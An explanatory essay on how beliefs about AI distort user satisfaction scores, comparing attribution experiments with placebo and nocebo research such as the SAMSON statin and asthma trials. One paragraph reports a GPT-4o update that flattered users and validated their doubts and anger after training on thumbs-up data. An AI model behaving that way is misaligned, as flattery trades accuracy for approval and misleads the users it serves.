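# How beliefs about AI change the ratings users give it

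## What a satisfaction score measures and how belief can enter it

Organisations often ask users to rate their AI systems and treat the ratings as a measure of how good the systems are. But every user already has views about AI, and these can affect the rating. Suppose two people ask the same chatbot the same question about a tax refund and get identical, correct answers. One trusts AI and gives the answer five out of five. The other partly suspects that the chatbot made it up and gives it three. Because the answers were identical, the two-point difference comes from the users.

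A *satisfaction score* is any number built from users' own ratings of a system. *Output quality* is how good a result is by a standard that does not depend on what the rater believes about its source, such as whether a refund arrived or what a person thinks of an answer without knowing where it came from. Satisfaction and output quality can differ for many reasons besides belief, including speed. In tests of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's AI assistant, people were more satisfied when the testers simulated faster replies, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. Faster replies are useful to users, but they do not make the answers more correct.

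Outside judges also rate conversations differently from users. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), three annotators read transcripts of people using an assistant for recipes and DIY jobs, and rated each conversation from the user's point of view. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 with each other but at only 0.24 with the users' own ratings. Users know things a transcript leaves out, such as how dinner turned out, which may explain the gap, so it doesn't prove that beliefs affected the ratings. But it does mean that a satisfaction score is a poor substitute for an outside judgement of quality, and that other factors, including users' beliefs about AI, could have a large effect on it.

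### The common measures

The customer satisfaction score, or CSAT, comes from a single question ("How satisfied are you?"), usually with five possible answers. SurveyMonkey's *CSAT Calculator* divides the number of satisfied answers by the number of all answers and multiplies by 100. On a five-point scale, the satisfied answers are normally the fours and fives. British government services use much the same question, and the standard form in *Get a GOV.UK feedback page* has five options, from "Very satisfied" to "Very dissatisfied".

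CSAT is the percentage of users who answer four or five, so the same drop in the average rating can lower it a lot or not at all. If distrust of AI makes 40 users in every hundred answer three instead of four, the average falls by 0.4 and CSAT falls by 40 percentage points. The average falls by the same amount if those 40 users answer four instead of five, but CSAT doesn't change.

Fred Reichheld of the consultancy Bain introduced the net promoter score in 2003. Customers rate from zero to ten how likely they are to recommend a company, product or brand to a friend or colleague. Those who answer nine or ten are promoters, and those who answer six or below are detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so if 50 of 100 customers are promoters and 20 are detractors, the score is 30. Because the question is about the company or product as a whole,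 answers can reflect advertising, news and friends' opinions as well as what the system did.

Many chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. This ties each rating to one output, but few people press the buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs ratings on about 200 turns, or 0.6% of the total, in Cider Chat, a coding assistant for software developers. A thumbs-up rate therefore reflects only the users who chose to rate, and strong feelings about AI may be one reason they did.

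Researchers tend to prefer longer questionnaires. Fred Davis, whose 1989 work on technology acceptance underlies many of them, defined perceived usefulness as the degree to which a person *believes* that a system would improve their job performance. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave participants a later scale from this family before and after they used a chatbot. Participants first rated statements such as "I think that I will find this chatbot useful", then rated the same statements in the past tense. People can answer such questions before seeing any output, so their later answers probably depend partly on their earlier ones.

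John Brooke's System Usability Scale (1996) has ten statements about things like ease, complexity and confidence. Each contributes 0 to 4 points, with the scoring reversed for negative statements, and multiplying the sum by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. None of the statements covers the quality of what users produce with the system, although that is part of Brooke's definition of usability, which HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) reproduces beside the items.

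### What people decide with them

The British government's guidance, *Measuring user satisfaction*, requires live government services to publish satisfaction data at least once a month and to use it when choosing which parts to change.

Companies use satisfaction scores to defend replacing staff. The payments firm Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in a month, with satisfaction on a par with human agents, The Decoder reported. In 2025 the firm again cited steady satisfaction, along with a 40% fall in service costs per transaction over two years, according to CX Dive.

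Ratings can also shape the next model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing it three days later. The problem was users' taste for agreeable answers rather than their prior beliefs about AI, but the case shows how much satisfaction scores can affect how a model is trained and whether it is released.

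Belief can also enter a score through the choice of raters. Britain's Department for Business and Trade ran a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* reports that 72% of users were satisfied or very satisfied, and that about 70% of the licences had gone to volunteers. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that the evaluation found no evidence of improved productivity. People who volunteer for an AI trial probably think better of AI than their colleagues do. The published figure combines volunteers with everyone else, so we can't tell how much of the 72% comes from that difference.

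### Three beliefs that are easy to confuse

General trust in AI is an attitude people carry from one system to the next. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, measured it with a short questionnaire and found that people with more positive attitudes to AI rated relationship advice more highly. The analysis pooled people who thought the advice came from a human with people who thought it came from AI, so some of the link may exist only because people who like AI are generous raters.

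Expectations of one system are narrower and come from its brand, price, launch publicity or earlier use. Someone who distrusts AI in general may still expect a lot from a particular product that a colleague praises. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven named AI chat platforms and found no statistically detectable difference in satisfaction between Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The three products may be equally good, or their reputations may have made up for differences in quality.

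High expectations can also lower a system's ratings. *Disconfirmation* is the gap between what a user expected and what the user then perceived. A user who expected a four and perceived a three has a disconfirmation of minus one, and is likely to be more annoyed than a user who expected a three. In Richard Oliver's theory, from around 1980, satisfaction depends on this gap as well as on expectations and perceived performance. Praising a system in advance may therefore raise or lower its ratings.

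Raters also hold a separate belief about who or what produced an output. The *actual source* is the person, AI system or particular model that produced it. The *believed source* is whoever or whatever the rater thinks produced it, whether or not a label said so. The believed source determines which of the rater's other attitudes apply, because someone who thinks a human wrote a chatbot's reply has no reason to apply their distrust of AI to it.

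People form such beliefs without any prompting. In one condition of *Beauty Is Human* (2026), participants read poems by named poets and by an AI program without being told who wrote which. They guessed the source correctly 47.3% of the time, slightly below chance. Holding the poem fixed, they rated poems they thought were human work 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale than poems they thought were AI work. But they could easily have liked a poem first and concluded for that reason that a human wrote it.

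### What belief can do to a rating

An *expectancy effect* is a change in an outcome caused by what a person expects rather than by the treatment or system itself. A *placebo effect* is an expectancy effect for the better and a *nocebo effect* is one for the worse. Both terms come from medical research on sham treatments. The equivalent of the sugar pill is *sham AI*, a system that experimenters describe to users as AI assistance but that does nothing. For example, in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people that an AI was adjusting the difficulty of their word puzzles when no adjustment took place.

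*Response bias* is a change in the answer a person gives without a change in what they experienced. A participant who enjoyed an AI-written poem may still mark it down because approving of it feels wrong. The rating would be the same if labeling the poem as AI-written had made it less enjoyable, so researchers cannot distinguish response bias from a changed experience by the rating alone.

### Separating the source from the belief

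Y(s, b) is the average rating that a group of people gives when the actual source is s and they believe the source is b. For example, Y(AI, human) is the average rating of AI output that people believe is human work. The sources can also be two models, so Y(GPT-4, GPT-5) is the average rating of GPT-4 by people who think they are using GPT-5. Y also depends on who is in the group. The two people with the tax question had the same s and b, but the belief "AI" affected their ratings differently. The score can therefore change when the mix of users changes, even if the system stays the same.

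The *source effect* is the change in a rating when the actual source changes and the believed source stays the same. The *label effect* is the change when the stated source changes and the output stays the same. If everyone believes the label, the label effect on AI output is Y(AI, AI) − Y(AI, human). But some people don't believe the label or don't notice it. In their first experiment, Festor and colleagues excluded 288 of 931 participants because they could not correctly recall their instructions, which included who had supposedly written the advice. If believing that an output came from AI rather than a human lowers its rating by 0.4 points, and only 70% of raters notice and believe the label, the measured label effect is −0.28.

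In ordinary use people generally know whether they are dealing with a machine, so a comparison of satisfaction with an AI service and a human one is a comparison of Y(AI, AI) with Y(human, human). Both the source and the belief differ between them. Adding and subtracting Y(AI, human) splits the gap in two:

Y(AI, AI) − Y(human, human) = [Y(AI, human) − Y(human, human)] + [Y(AI, AI) − Y(AI, human)]

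The first bracket is a source effect and the second is a label effect. The equation always holds. If the label effect is the same for human output as for AI output, the two effects do not interact, so there is only one source effect and one label effect, and the open gap is their sum.

Suppose a company compares replies from its AI system with replies from its staff. Blind raters give the AI replies 4.2 on average and the human replies 4.0. For simplicity, assume that the blind raters think a person wrote every reply, and that believing AI wrote a reply lowers its rating by 0.4 points.

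| | Rater believes a human wrote it | Rater believes AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Human reply | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| AI reply | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The AI replies score 0.2 higher in either column. But when customers know who wrote each reply, the company sees only the top left and bottom right cells, where its staff score 4.0 and the AI scores 3.8, so the ranking is reversed. This happens whenever the label effect has the opposite sign to the source effect and is larger in size. With a label effect of −0.1, the AI would still have led, by 4.1 to 4.0. Enthusiasm for AI can also reverse the ranking. AI replies that would score 3.8 blind would score 4.2 with a label effect of +0.4, above the 4.0 for the better human replies. Klarna's finding of equal satisfaction is consistent with a better assistant that customers mark down for being AI, a worse one that they mark up, or no difference in quality and no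 label effect.

The effects can also interact. If the AI label still lowers ratings of AI replies by 0.4 but lowers ratings of human replies by only 0.1, perhaps because it sends people looking for flaws that only the AI replies have, the top right cell becomes 3.9. The AI replies then score 0.2 higher among people who think a human wrote them and 0.1 lower among people who think AI did. There is no single source effect to report, and anyone who claims that one source is better has to specify what raters believed. The open comparison is still 3.8 against 4.0, so the company can't tell from it which of the two tables is correct.

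Researchers need an experiment to fill in the missing cells. *Blinding* removes the stated source so that raters don't know which source or treatment they are judging, although they may still guess. Changing only the label on a fixed set of outputs measures the label's effect, but it leaves open whether people respond differently to AI and human work itself, as Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) point out in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. A *crossed design* varies the actual source and the stated source independently, so researchers can estimate the effect of each.

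Festor and colleagues used one. Their participants rated, on a five-point scale, how satisfied they would be to receive a piece of relationship advice.

| | Label: human | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written advice | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Advice from GPT-4 | 4.13 | 3.91 |

When both were labelled as human-written, GPT-4's advice scored 0.49 higher than the human-written advice. The AI label lowered the score of GPT-4's advice by 0.22, so a comparison using the true labels would have shown a gap of only 0.27, ranking the two correctly but understating the difference by almost half. The AI label also lowered the score of the human-written advice by 0.12. The difference between these two reductions (the interaction) was not statistically significant, and in this first experiment the label effect did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance either. The label effect was significant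 when the experiment was repeated with the label on every page, with advice labelled as AI scoring 0.31 lower.

Belief can therefore reverse a ranking in principle, but in this case it only shrank a lead. How far belief distorts satisfaction scores in general depends on whether it changes ratings when the output stays the same, in which direction it changes them, and whether it still does so in surveys of real use, where people have their own reasons to care whether the system works.

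## Believed treatment and reported outcomes in medicine

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. A patient who feels better after taking a tablet may be responding to the drug or to the belief that it will help, or may have been about to recover anyway. Researchers can often tell these apart by comparing patients who take the drug with patients who take a tablet with no drug in it, or no tablet at all.

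### How expectations form

Irving Kirsch's account of placebo effects, the best known in psychology, distinguishes two kinds of expectation. A *stimulus expectancy* is about the outside world, such as expecting money or recognition for doing something. A *response expectancy* is about one's own involuntary reactions, such as expecting a painkiller to reduce pain, according to *Patients’ Expectations Regarding Medical Treatment*. Unlike expecting an outside event, expecting pain relief can help bring it about. *A randomized trial investigating the impact of response expectancy* quotes Kirsch calling the effects of response expectancies a form of self-fulfilling prophecy.

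Words are the simplest way to create an expectation. *Putting the 'Art' Into the 'Art of Medicine'* describes an experiment in which researchers injected capsaicin, the irritant in chilli peppers, into healthy volunteers' hands and feet, then put an inert cream on only some of the injected places. The volunteers expected less pain only where the cream was, and their pain ratings matched those expectations. A generally better mood would not explain this result, because it would have lowered the ratings everywhere.

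Rutherford and colleagues told some depressed patients in an antidepressant trial that they would definitely get the drug, and told others that they might get either the drug or a placebo. *Placebo and the law of identification*, which criticises expectancy theory, reports that the first group expected more improvement and that 53.8% of them responded to treatment, compared with 25% of the second group. What patients were told may not explain the whole gap, because some of the second group were due to get a placebo.

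Past experience also creates expectations. Fabrizio Benedetti and colleagues caused pain in volunteers' arms with an inflatable cuff and measured how much they could tolerate. On the second and third days they gave the volunteers either morphine or another painkiller, ketorolac, and on the fourth day a placebo. The placebo raised pain tolerance in both groups. *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* (Annoni, 2013) reports that naloxone, which blocks the receptors morphine acts on, removed the effect in people who had previously taken morphine but not in those who had taken ketorolac. This result is hard to explain as politeness, since naloxone has no obvious effect on how polite volunteers are.

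Kirsch thought that past experience produces placebo effects by creating expectancies. *Classical Conditioning as a Distinct Mechanism of Placebo Effects* argues that learned associations can also produce them without expectancies. A questionnaire about beliefs may miss these learned reactions, because people can report an expectancy but may be unaware of a learned reaction.

Expectations also spread between people. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) lists reports from friends and family, media coverage and package leaflets among the things that may lead patients to expect side effects. Seeing someone else react badly to a drug could presumably do the same.

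### Why people on placebo get better

The placebo effect is only the part of a placebo group's improvement that comes from the experience of treatment. Vollert, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Placebo Response in Objective and Subjective Outcome Measures*, call the whole improvement the *placebo response*, whatever its cause.

Some of the remaining improvement is natural recovery, and some is *regression to the mean*, the tendency for an extreme measurement to be followed by a more typical one. Suppose someone's back pain varies between three and seven out of ten, and they see a doctor whenever it reaches seven. The pain will usually be lower a week later, whatever the doctor did.

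Vollert and colleagues examined 788 patients in the placebo groups of five trials for rheumatoid arthritis. Over 12 weeks, average pain fell by 14 points from 59 on a 100-point scale. Two blood markers of inflammation also improved. Belief may have reduced the inflammation, but the trials admitted only patients whose markers were above a minimum level, so many may have joined when their inflammation was unusually high.

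In the placebo groups of the arthritis trials that Vollert and colleagues analyzed, patients who started with more pain improved more (a correlation of 0.47). But a reading that is high by chance raises both the starting value and the later fall, so some correlation would appear even if severity made no difference. When the researchers replaced the starting value with the average of the first and 12-week readings, which removes most of this artificial link, the correlation fell to 0.16 for pain and to 0.08 and 0.02 for the two blood markers. Regression to the mean therefore probably explains much of the improvement. Most patients were also taking standard arthritis drugs, and none of the trials had an untreated group, so the trials can't show how much of the improvement was a placebo effect.

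With an untreated group, the calculation is simple. Howick, Friedemann and colleagues (2013), in *Are Treatments More Effective than Placebos?*, use two subtractions:

Placebo effect = outcome on placebo − outcome with no treatment

Treatment effect = outcome on treatment − outcome on placebo

Natural recovery and regression to the mean should be about the same in the treatment, placebo and untreated groups, so they cancel out when the groups are compared. But researchers can't blind the comparison between placebo and no treatment, because untreated people know that they are untreated. Howick and colleagues point out that polite patients on placebo may report an improvement they didn't feel. The difference between the placebo and untreated groups therefore measures the placebo effect plus any response bias.

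### The SAMSON statin trial

Howard and colleagues compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with placebo and with no tablets in a British trial called SAMSON. Most people who start taking statins stop, usually because of side effects. Yet in blinded trials with more than 80,000 participants, people on statins had no more symptoms than people on placebo.

The researchers recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of intolerable symptoms, most often muscle ache. Each received 12 bottles, one per month, in random order. Four contained a statin (20 mg of atorvastatin), four contained identical-looking placebo tablets and four were empty. Participants scored their symptoms every day in a phone app, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst imaginable. They could stop a month's tablets early if the symptoms became intolerable. The main analysis then used estimated scores for the remaining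 days, so that the relief after stopping didn't lower the average. Forty-nine participants completed the year.

| | No tablets | Placebo | Statin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average symptom score | 8.0 | 15.4 | 16.3 |
| Months of tablets stopped early | n/a | 17.2% | 21.6% |

Both the statin and the placebo clearly made people feel worse than taking no tablets. Symptom scores and how often people stopped early did not differ statistically significantly between the statin and the placebo.

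The *nocebo ratio* is the share of the extra symptoms on statins that also appears on placebo:

Nocebo ratio = (placebo − no tablets) ÷ (statin − no tablets) = (15.4 − 8.0) ÷ (16.3 − 8.0) = 7.4 ÷ 8.3 ≈ 0.89

Scores were 8.3 points higher in statin months than in months without tablets. Of those points, 7.4 came from taking a tablet that might be a statin and 0.9 from the statin itself, so someone who compared only those two kinds of month would have wrongly attributed all 8.3 to the drug. The share that came from taking a tablet is 0.89 by these figures. Howard and colleagues report 0.90, and the difference is presumably due to rounding in the averages.

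The researchers had originally planned to calculate a ratio for each participant and average the ratios, but some participants had almost the same symptoms on statins as with no tablets, or fewer. Someone who scored 10 with no tablets, 16 on placebo and 10.1 on the statin would have a ratio of 60. The planned method gave an average of 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval from −62.3 to 66.7, which is too wide to be useful. An independent statistician advised them to pool the scores first. They made this change after seeing some of the results, which is normally a reason for caution, but the three average scores support the same conclusion without any ratio.

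The timing of symptoms did not reliably indicate their cause either. Symptom scores fell by more than half within three days of stopping on 50% of occasions with the statin and 60% with the placebo. Patients and doctors often take such quick relief as proof that the drug caused the symptoms. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* (Howard, Wood and Francis, 2022) explains that patients also tend to stop a drug when symptoms are at their worst and restart it when they feel well, so regression to the mean makes the drug seem responsible both times.

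Participants discussed their own results with a doctor and nurse. Six months after the trial, half of the 60 were taking statins again. SAMSON had no comparison group without this discussion, so we don't know how many would have restarted anyway.

The 90% figure applies only to people who had already given up statins because of symptoms that began within two weeks. They probably had stronger negative expectations than most patients. They also knew when a bottle was empty, so some of the 7.4 points could be response bias, with participants giving the answers they thought the researchers expected. But participants stopped 38 of the 221 placebo months early because of intolerable symptoms, so response bias probably doesn't explain the reports of at least some of them.

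### Believed and actual brain stimulation

In SAMSON, the months with tablets were chosen at random. In *The importance of individual beliefs in assessing treatment efficacy*, Fassi, Hochman and colleagues (2024) studied which treatment people thought they had received, which was not randomly assigned. They reanalysed four datasets from brain stimulation trials, with 387 participants in total. Brain stimulation applies magnetic pulses or a weak electric current through the scalp, and the sham version imitates the sounds or sensations without the full stimulation.

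For each dataset, Fassi and colleagues built a statistical model that predicted outcomes from the actual treatment, then tested whether adding the believed treatment improved the model. They also tested whether adding the actual treatment improved a model based on the believed treatment.

| Participants | Stimulation | When researchers asked about belief | What helped to explain the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
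| 121 patients with treatment-resistant depression | Magnetic, 3 or 6 weeks | At the end | Belief only |
| 52 older patients with depression | Deep magnetic, 4 weeks | Early in treatment | Belief and treatment in combination |
| 64 adults with ADHD | Electrical, 4 weeks at home | At the end | Belief and treatment separately |
| 150 healthy adults | Electrical, one session | At the end | Belief only |

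In the first dataset, depression scores fell 6.7 points more by week six among patients who thought they had received real stimulation than among those who thought they had received the sham. Adding the actual treatment to a model that already included belief did not improve it. In the ADHD trial, belief and actual treatment both mattered. Believing the treatment was real was associated with a symptom score 3.3 points lower, and receiving the real treatment with a score 4.2 points lower. Among the healthy adults, who did a dull attention task, those who believed they had received real stimulation reported more mind-wandering, and the stronger they thought the current had been, the more they reported.

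In the second dataset, the patients who improved most received real stimulation but thought it was the sham. This doesn't fit the simple idea that believing in a treatment makes it work. Belief and treatment interacted. Real stimulation worked better than sham stimulation among patients who thought they had the sham, but there was no significant difference among those who thought they had the real treatment. Fassi and colleagues suggest that the early question may have picked up expectations rather than any benefit patients had already noticed, but they say they thought of this explanation after seeing the result. With 52 patients split into four groups, the pattern could also be due to chance.

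Belief can also explain outcomes better than treatment does because the treatment has little effect. These four datasets may not be typical. Many researchers whom Fassi and colleagues asked for data had never recorded what participants believed, and in another study they describe, the actual treatment explained effects that belief could not.

### When improvement causes the belief

A more basic objection is that the outcome may shape the belief. Suppose real stimulation relieves one patient's depression but not another's. If a researcher asks them at the end of the trial which treatment they think they had, the one who recovered will probably guess that it was real, and the other will probably guess that it was the sham. Belief would then predict the outcome very well even if it had no influence on it.

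Fassi and colleagues accept that improvement may have shaped patients' beliefs about their treatment in the two datasets in which only belief mattered, because researchers asked about those beliefs at the end. Researchers asked early, before any clear improvement, only in the trial with older patients, so that trial is the best protected against this objection. It is also the one in which people who believed in their treatment didn't do best.

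*Mechanisms of Perceived Treatment Assignment and Subsequent Expectancy Effects* (Laferton, Vijapura and colleagues, 2018) had better data for telling whether belief affected outcomes or outcomes affected belief. It reanalysed a 12-week depression trial that compared the antidepressant escitalopram, a supplement called SAMe and a placebo. Before treatment, at week six and at week 12, patients guessed which one they had been assigned. The three groups improved by similar amounts.

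For each extra point of improvement on the depression scale by week six, the odds that patients would guess that they were on an active treatment rose by 23%. Every patient who had improved by 13 points or more made that guess. Side effects and the actual treatment did not predict what patients guessed.

Patients' guesses then predicted later improvement. Among patients with the same week-six score and the same actual treatment, those who thought they were on an active treatment scored 3.1 points lower (less depressed) at week 12. The actual treatment again did not predict improvement. Improvement may therefore strengthen patients' belief that they are on an active treatment, and that belief may lead to more improvement.

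The evidence for the second step is weaker than for the first. It comes from 83 patients, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 6.1 points. The trial did not assign the week-six beliefs at random, so a patient who was starting to sleep better might have guessed "active" before the depression score fully reflected the recovery. Laferton and colleagues also found no sign that the expectations patients held before treatment affected the results. Most patients had expected to get SAMe, perhaps because the trial's advertisements had promoted it, although they knew that all three options were equally likely.

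Asking about expectations before treatment begins prevents the outcome from influencing the answer. *Treatment expectations but not preference affect outcome* (Beasley, Ferguson-Jones and Macfarlane, 2017) uses a trial that gave 442 people with chronic widespread pain exercise, talking therapy by telephone, both or their usual care. Before learning their group, participants stated what they expected from each option and which they preferred. At the end of treatment, 36.6% of those who had expected their treatment to help said they were much better, compared with 15.0% of those who had not. Getting the treatment they preferred made no clear difference.

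But even an expectation recorded in advance may predict an outcome without causing it. Only 9% of participants expected usual care to help, and these low expectations may well have been accurate. The percentages above imply that the odds of a good outcome were about 3.3 times as high among people who expected improvement, and adjusting for other differences reduced this to about 2.0. People with less severe pain were also more likely to expect exercise to help, and they may have known what they could manage.

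The only way to be sure that belief affects outcomes is to vary belief at random and compare the outcomes. SAMSON came close to this by randomising whether people took tablets. A correlation between belief and outcome, however strong, can't establish that belief is the cause. This also limits any statistical correction for participants who guess their treatment.

### Lung function and reported relief in asthma

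No instrument can directly verify a report of pain or sadness, but in asthma, researchers can compare how patients feel with how well their lungs work. Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues (2011), in *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma*, made this comparison in 46 patients who had responded to albuterol, a drug that opens the airways, in an earlier test. Of these patients, 39 completed the trial.

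Over 12 visits, each patient received an albuterol inhaler three times, a placebo inhaler three times, sham acupuncture three times and no treatment three times, in random order. Staff measured how much air the patient could force out in one second, repeating the test every 20 minutes for two hours. Patients also rated their improvement from 0 (none) to 10 (complete), which the researchers converted to percentages, and said whether they thought the treatment was genuine.

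| | Albuterol | Placebo inhaler | Sham acupuncture | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in lung function | 20.1% | 7.5% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| Improvement that patients reported | 50% | 45% | 46% | 21% |
| Share who thought it was genuine | 73% | 66% | 85% | n/a |

Howick and colleagues' two subtractions give opposite results for lung function and reported improvement. The placebo inhaler raised lung function by 0.4 percentage points more than no treatment did, and albuterol raised it by another 12.6. For reported improvement, the placebo inhaler added 24 points over no treatment, and albuterol's further 5 points were not statistically significant. A clinic that judged its treatments only by patients' ratings would conclude that sham acupuncture works about as well as albuterol.

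The patients may really have felt better, since breathing can become more comfortable without any change in airflow, or they may have been polite. Wechsler and colleagues think politeness unlikely, because patients also reported some improvement when they had received nothing and had no reason to expect improvement. That argument is not very strong, because only patients who had just had a treatment, such as acupuncture, had someone to be polite to about it. The rating scale was also new and could not record worsening symptoms.

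Wechsler and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which researchers presented the treatment more optimistically to some of the 610 asthma patients than to others. The optimistic presentation improved what patients on placebo reported but did not change their objective measures. It changed neither for patients on the real drug, montelukast. So praising a treatment doesn't always raise patients' ratings, even of their own symptoms.

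### Self-reported and objective outcomes across trials

Pooled results are mostly consistent with the asthma trial. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 randomised trials with a total of 4,648 participants. Participants knew they were getting a placebo, but most also heard an encouraging explanation, for example that the placebo effect is powerful and that the body responds automatically.

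Open-label placebos improved self-reported outcomes by 0.39 standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers combine results from different scales. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a moderate one. The effect on objective outcomes, meaning physiological or behavioural measurements, was 0.09 and not statistically significant. The difference between the two effects was significant. But only 17 comparisons used objective outcomes, against 55 for self-reports, and the 95% confidence interval for the objective effect runs from −0.12 to 0.29, so a small effect on objective measures is still possible.

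Response bias could easily contribute here, because participants know which group they are in and can infer from the encouraging explanation which result the researchers hope for. In seven comparisons, the control group received the same inert substance with a neutral technical explanation, and the effect was still 0.50. The explanation therefore seems to matter more than the act of taking the placebo, though it could have changed either participants' experience or their answers.

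Fendel and colleagues also cite results for placebos that patients did not know were placebos. The effect was 0.26 for patient-reported outcomes and 0.13 for observer-rated outcomes, and both were statistically significant. The gap between the two kinds of measure is smaller here but still present.

Howick and colleagues found a less consistent pattern when they compared the size of treatment and placebo effects in 152 trial reports with treated, placebo and untreated groups. For outcomes on a continuous scale, the two effects were about equal when patients reported the outcome, while treatment effects were probably larger when observers did, as expected if belief mainly changes reports. For yes-or-no outcomes, however, treatment effects were clearly larger when patients reported the outcome and only marginally larger when observers did. Comparing patient-reported with observer-reported outcomes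 also partly means comparing different illnesses, since trials for pain and depression nearly always depend on what patients say.

Placebos sometimes change objective measures. Annoni describes a study in which a placebo reduced muscle rigidity in people with Parkinson's disease and slowed neuron firing in a part of the brain where surgeons had placed electrodes. The effects resembled those of the drug apomorphine, but placebo effects in Parkinson's are generally smaller, shorter and less reliable than the drug's. Brain scans also show weaker responses to painful heat in parts of the pain system when people believe that an inert cream is a painkiller. Expectation can therefore change the body, at least in conditions that depend directly on the brain systems that expectation affects. There is much less evidence that expectation can open the airways of people with asthma.

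### From symptoms to product ratings

An organisation that only surveys its AI users is like a clinic that asks asthma patients how they feel but never tests their lungs. Patients who believe they have been treated can report relief even when their lung function hasn't changed. Similarly, users' beliefs about an AI can raise their satisfaction even when the quality of its output stays the same.

Regression to the mean can affect AI ratings as well as medical outcomes. A company that replaces its chatbot after an unusually bad month will probably see its satisfaction score rise, even if the new chatbot is no better. As in medicine, improvement can also cause belief. Users who say they trust a system and also rate it highly may trust it because it has worked well for them, just as people who liked a poem may have concluded that a human wrote it.

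A patient reporting a symptom describes their own state, while a user rating a product judges something else. If someone expects a tablet to ease a headache and the headache then hurts less, they are better off, whatever was in the tablet. But a user's belief that a chatbot's tax advice is correct doesn't make it correct. In Kirsch's terms, this belief is a stimulus expectancy, and the evidence for self-fulfilling expectations is mostly about response expectancies. An increase in a patient's reported relief due to belief may therefore be a benefit, but an increase in a user's rating of accuracy due to belief is an error.

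Many survey questions, such as "How satisfied are you?", ask about the user's own state, but organisations treat the answers as information about the system. Expectations might change reactions such as frustration, confidence and a sense of ease in the way they change pain. Researchers still have to find out whether expectations change what users of AI feel or only how they answer.

The size of the medical effects doesn't carry over to AI ratings, and the direction may not either. SAMSON's participants couldn't reliably tell a statin from a placebo by how they felt, but a programmer can run the code that an assistant wrote. The results can correct a false belief about the assistant, but they can also disappoint. Patients who expect a lot of relief often report more of it, while high expectations of a product may lower its rating if it falls short.

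## Identical outputs labelled as AI or human

In an *attribution experiment*, researchers show everyone the same output, such as a poem, and randomly tell some people that a human made it and others that an AI did. Because the two groups should be alike on average and they judge the same thing, a difference between their average ratings is a label effect.

For *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, write two cheerful summer stories of about 200 words. Above the story, some readers saw the name J. Taylor, "an American short fiction writer", others saw Claude, "an AI system specialized in creative writing", and the rest saw no author. Because Claude wrote both stories, the experiment can't measure the effect of who actually wrote a story.

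The result also depends on which human the label mentions. Researchers have compared AI with a poet, a physician, a nurse and "a participant in a prior study", and readers may well expect more from a poet than from a study participant. Some of the apparent penalty for AI may therefore come from readers' respect for the particular human named in the label.

Some readers also pay little attention to the label. Of Todasco and Cesare's 300 readers, 43 could not say afterwards who had supposedly written the story. Researchers often exclude such people, but this can undo some of the benefit of random assignment. Among readers who saw J. Taylor's name above one of the two stories, 27% failed the recall question, compared with 12% of everyone else, so the readers who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive.

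### Creative writing

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 attribution experiments with 27,491 participants. They preregistered every experiment, filing their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later. Each participant read one piece of creative writing, usually by ChatGPT, and rated it for qualities such as creativity and enjoyment.

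Ratings were 6.2% lower on average when participants believed AI was involved, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. *The authenticity penalty*, a magazine summary of the research, reports a difference of 0.24 standard deviations, which was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments. An effect of this size is hard to notice in individual readers. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a random reader who saw the AI label about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

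The researchers tried repeatedly to remove the penalty. They varied the narrator, the format and the characters, and asked some readers to judge coherence instead of artistry. They also gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture, which made the penalty larger in one experiment, but two repeats did not confirm the increase. Articles about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities changed what participants thought AI could do, but not how they rated the work attributed to it.

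Describing the text as a collaboration between a person and an AI brought about the same penalty as describing it as AI alone. This was true even when the texts were prize-winning short stories by human authors, so the penalty isn't limited to mediocre writing. One experiment also measured behaviour by letting participants give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece. The label didn't significantly affect that choice, although in the same experiment it clearly lowered ratings of appeal only when the AI had a human name and picture.

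Raj and colleagues think the penalty exists because people find AI writing less authentic. In their statistical model, perceived authenticity accounted for 0.29 of the total 0.33 fall. But the authenticity ratings came from the same participants, and the researchers did not vary authenticity at random. Calling writing "inauthentic" may also mean little more than that a machine wrote it, in which case the model does not explain the penalty.

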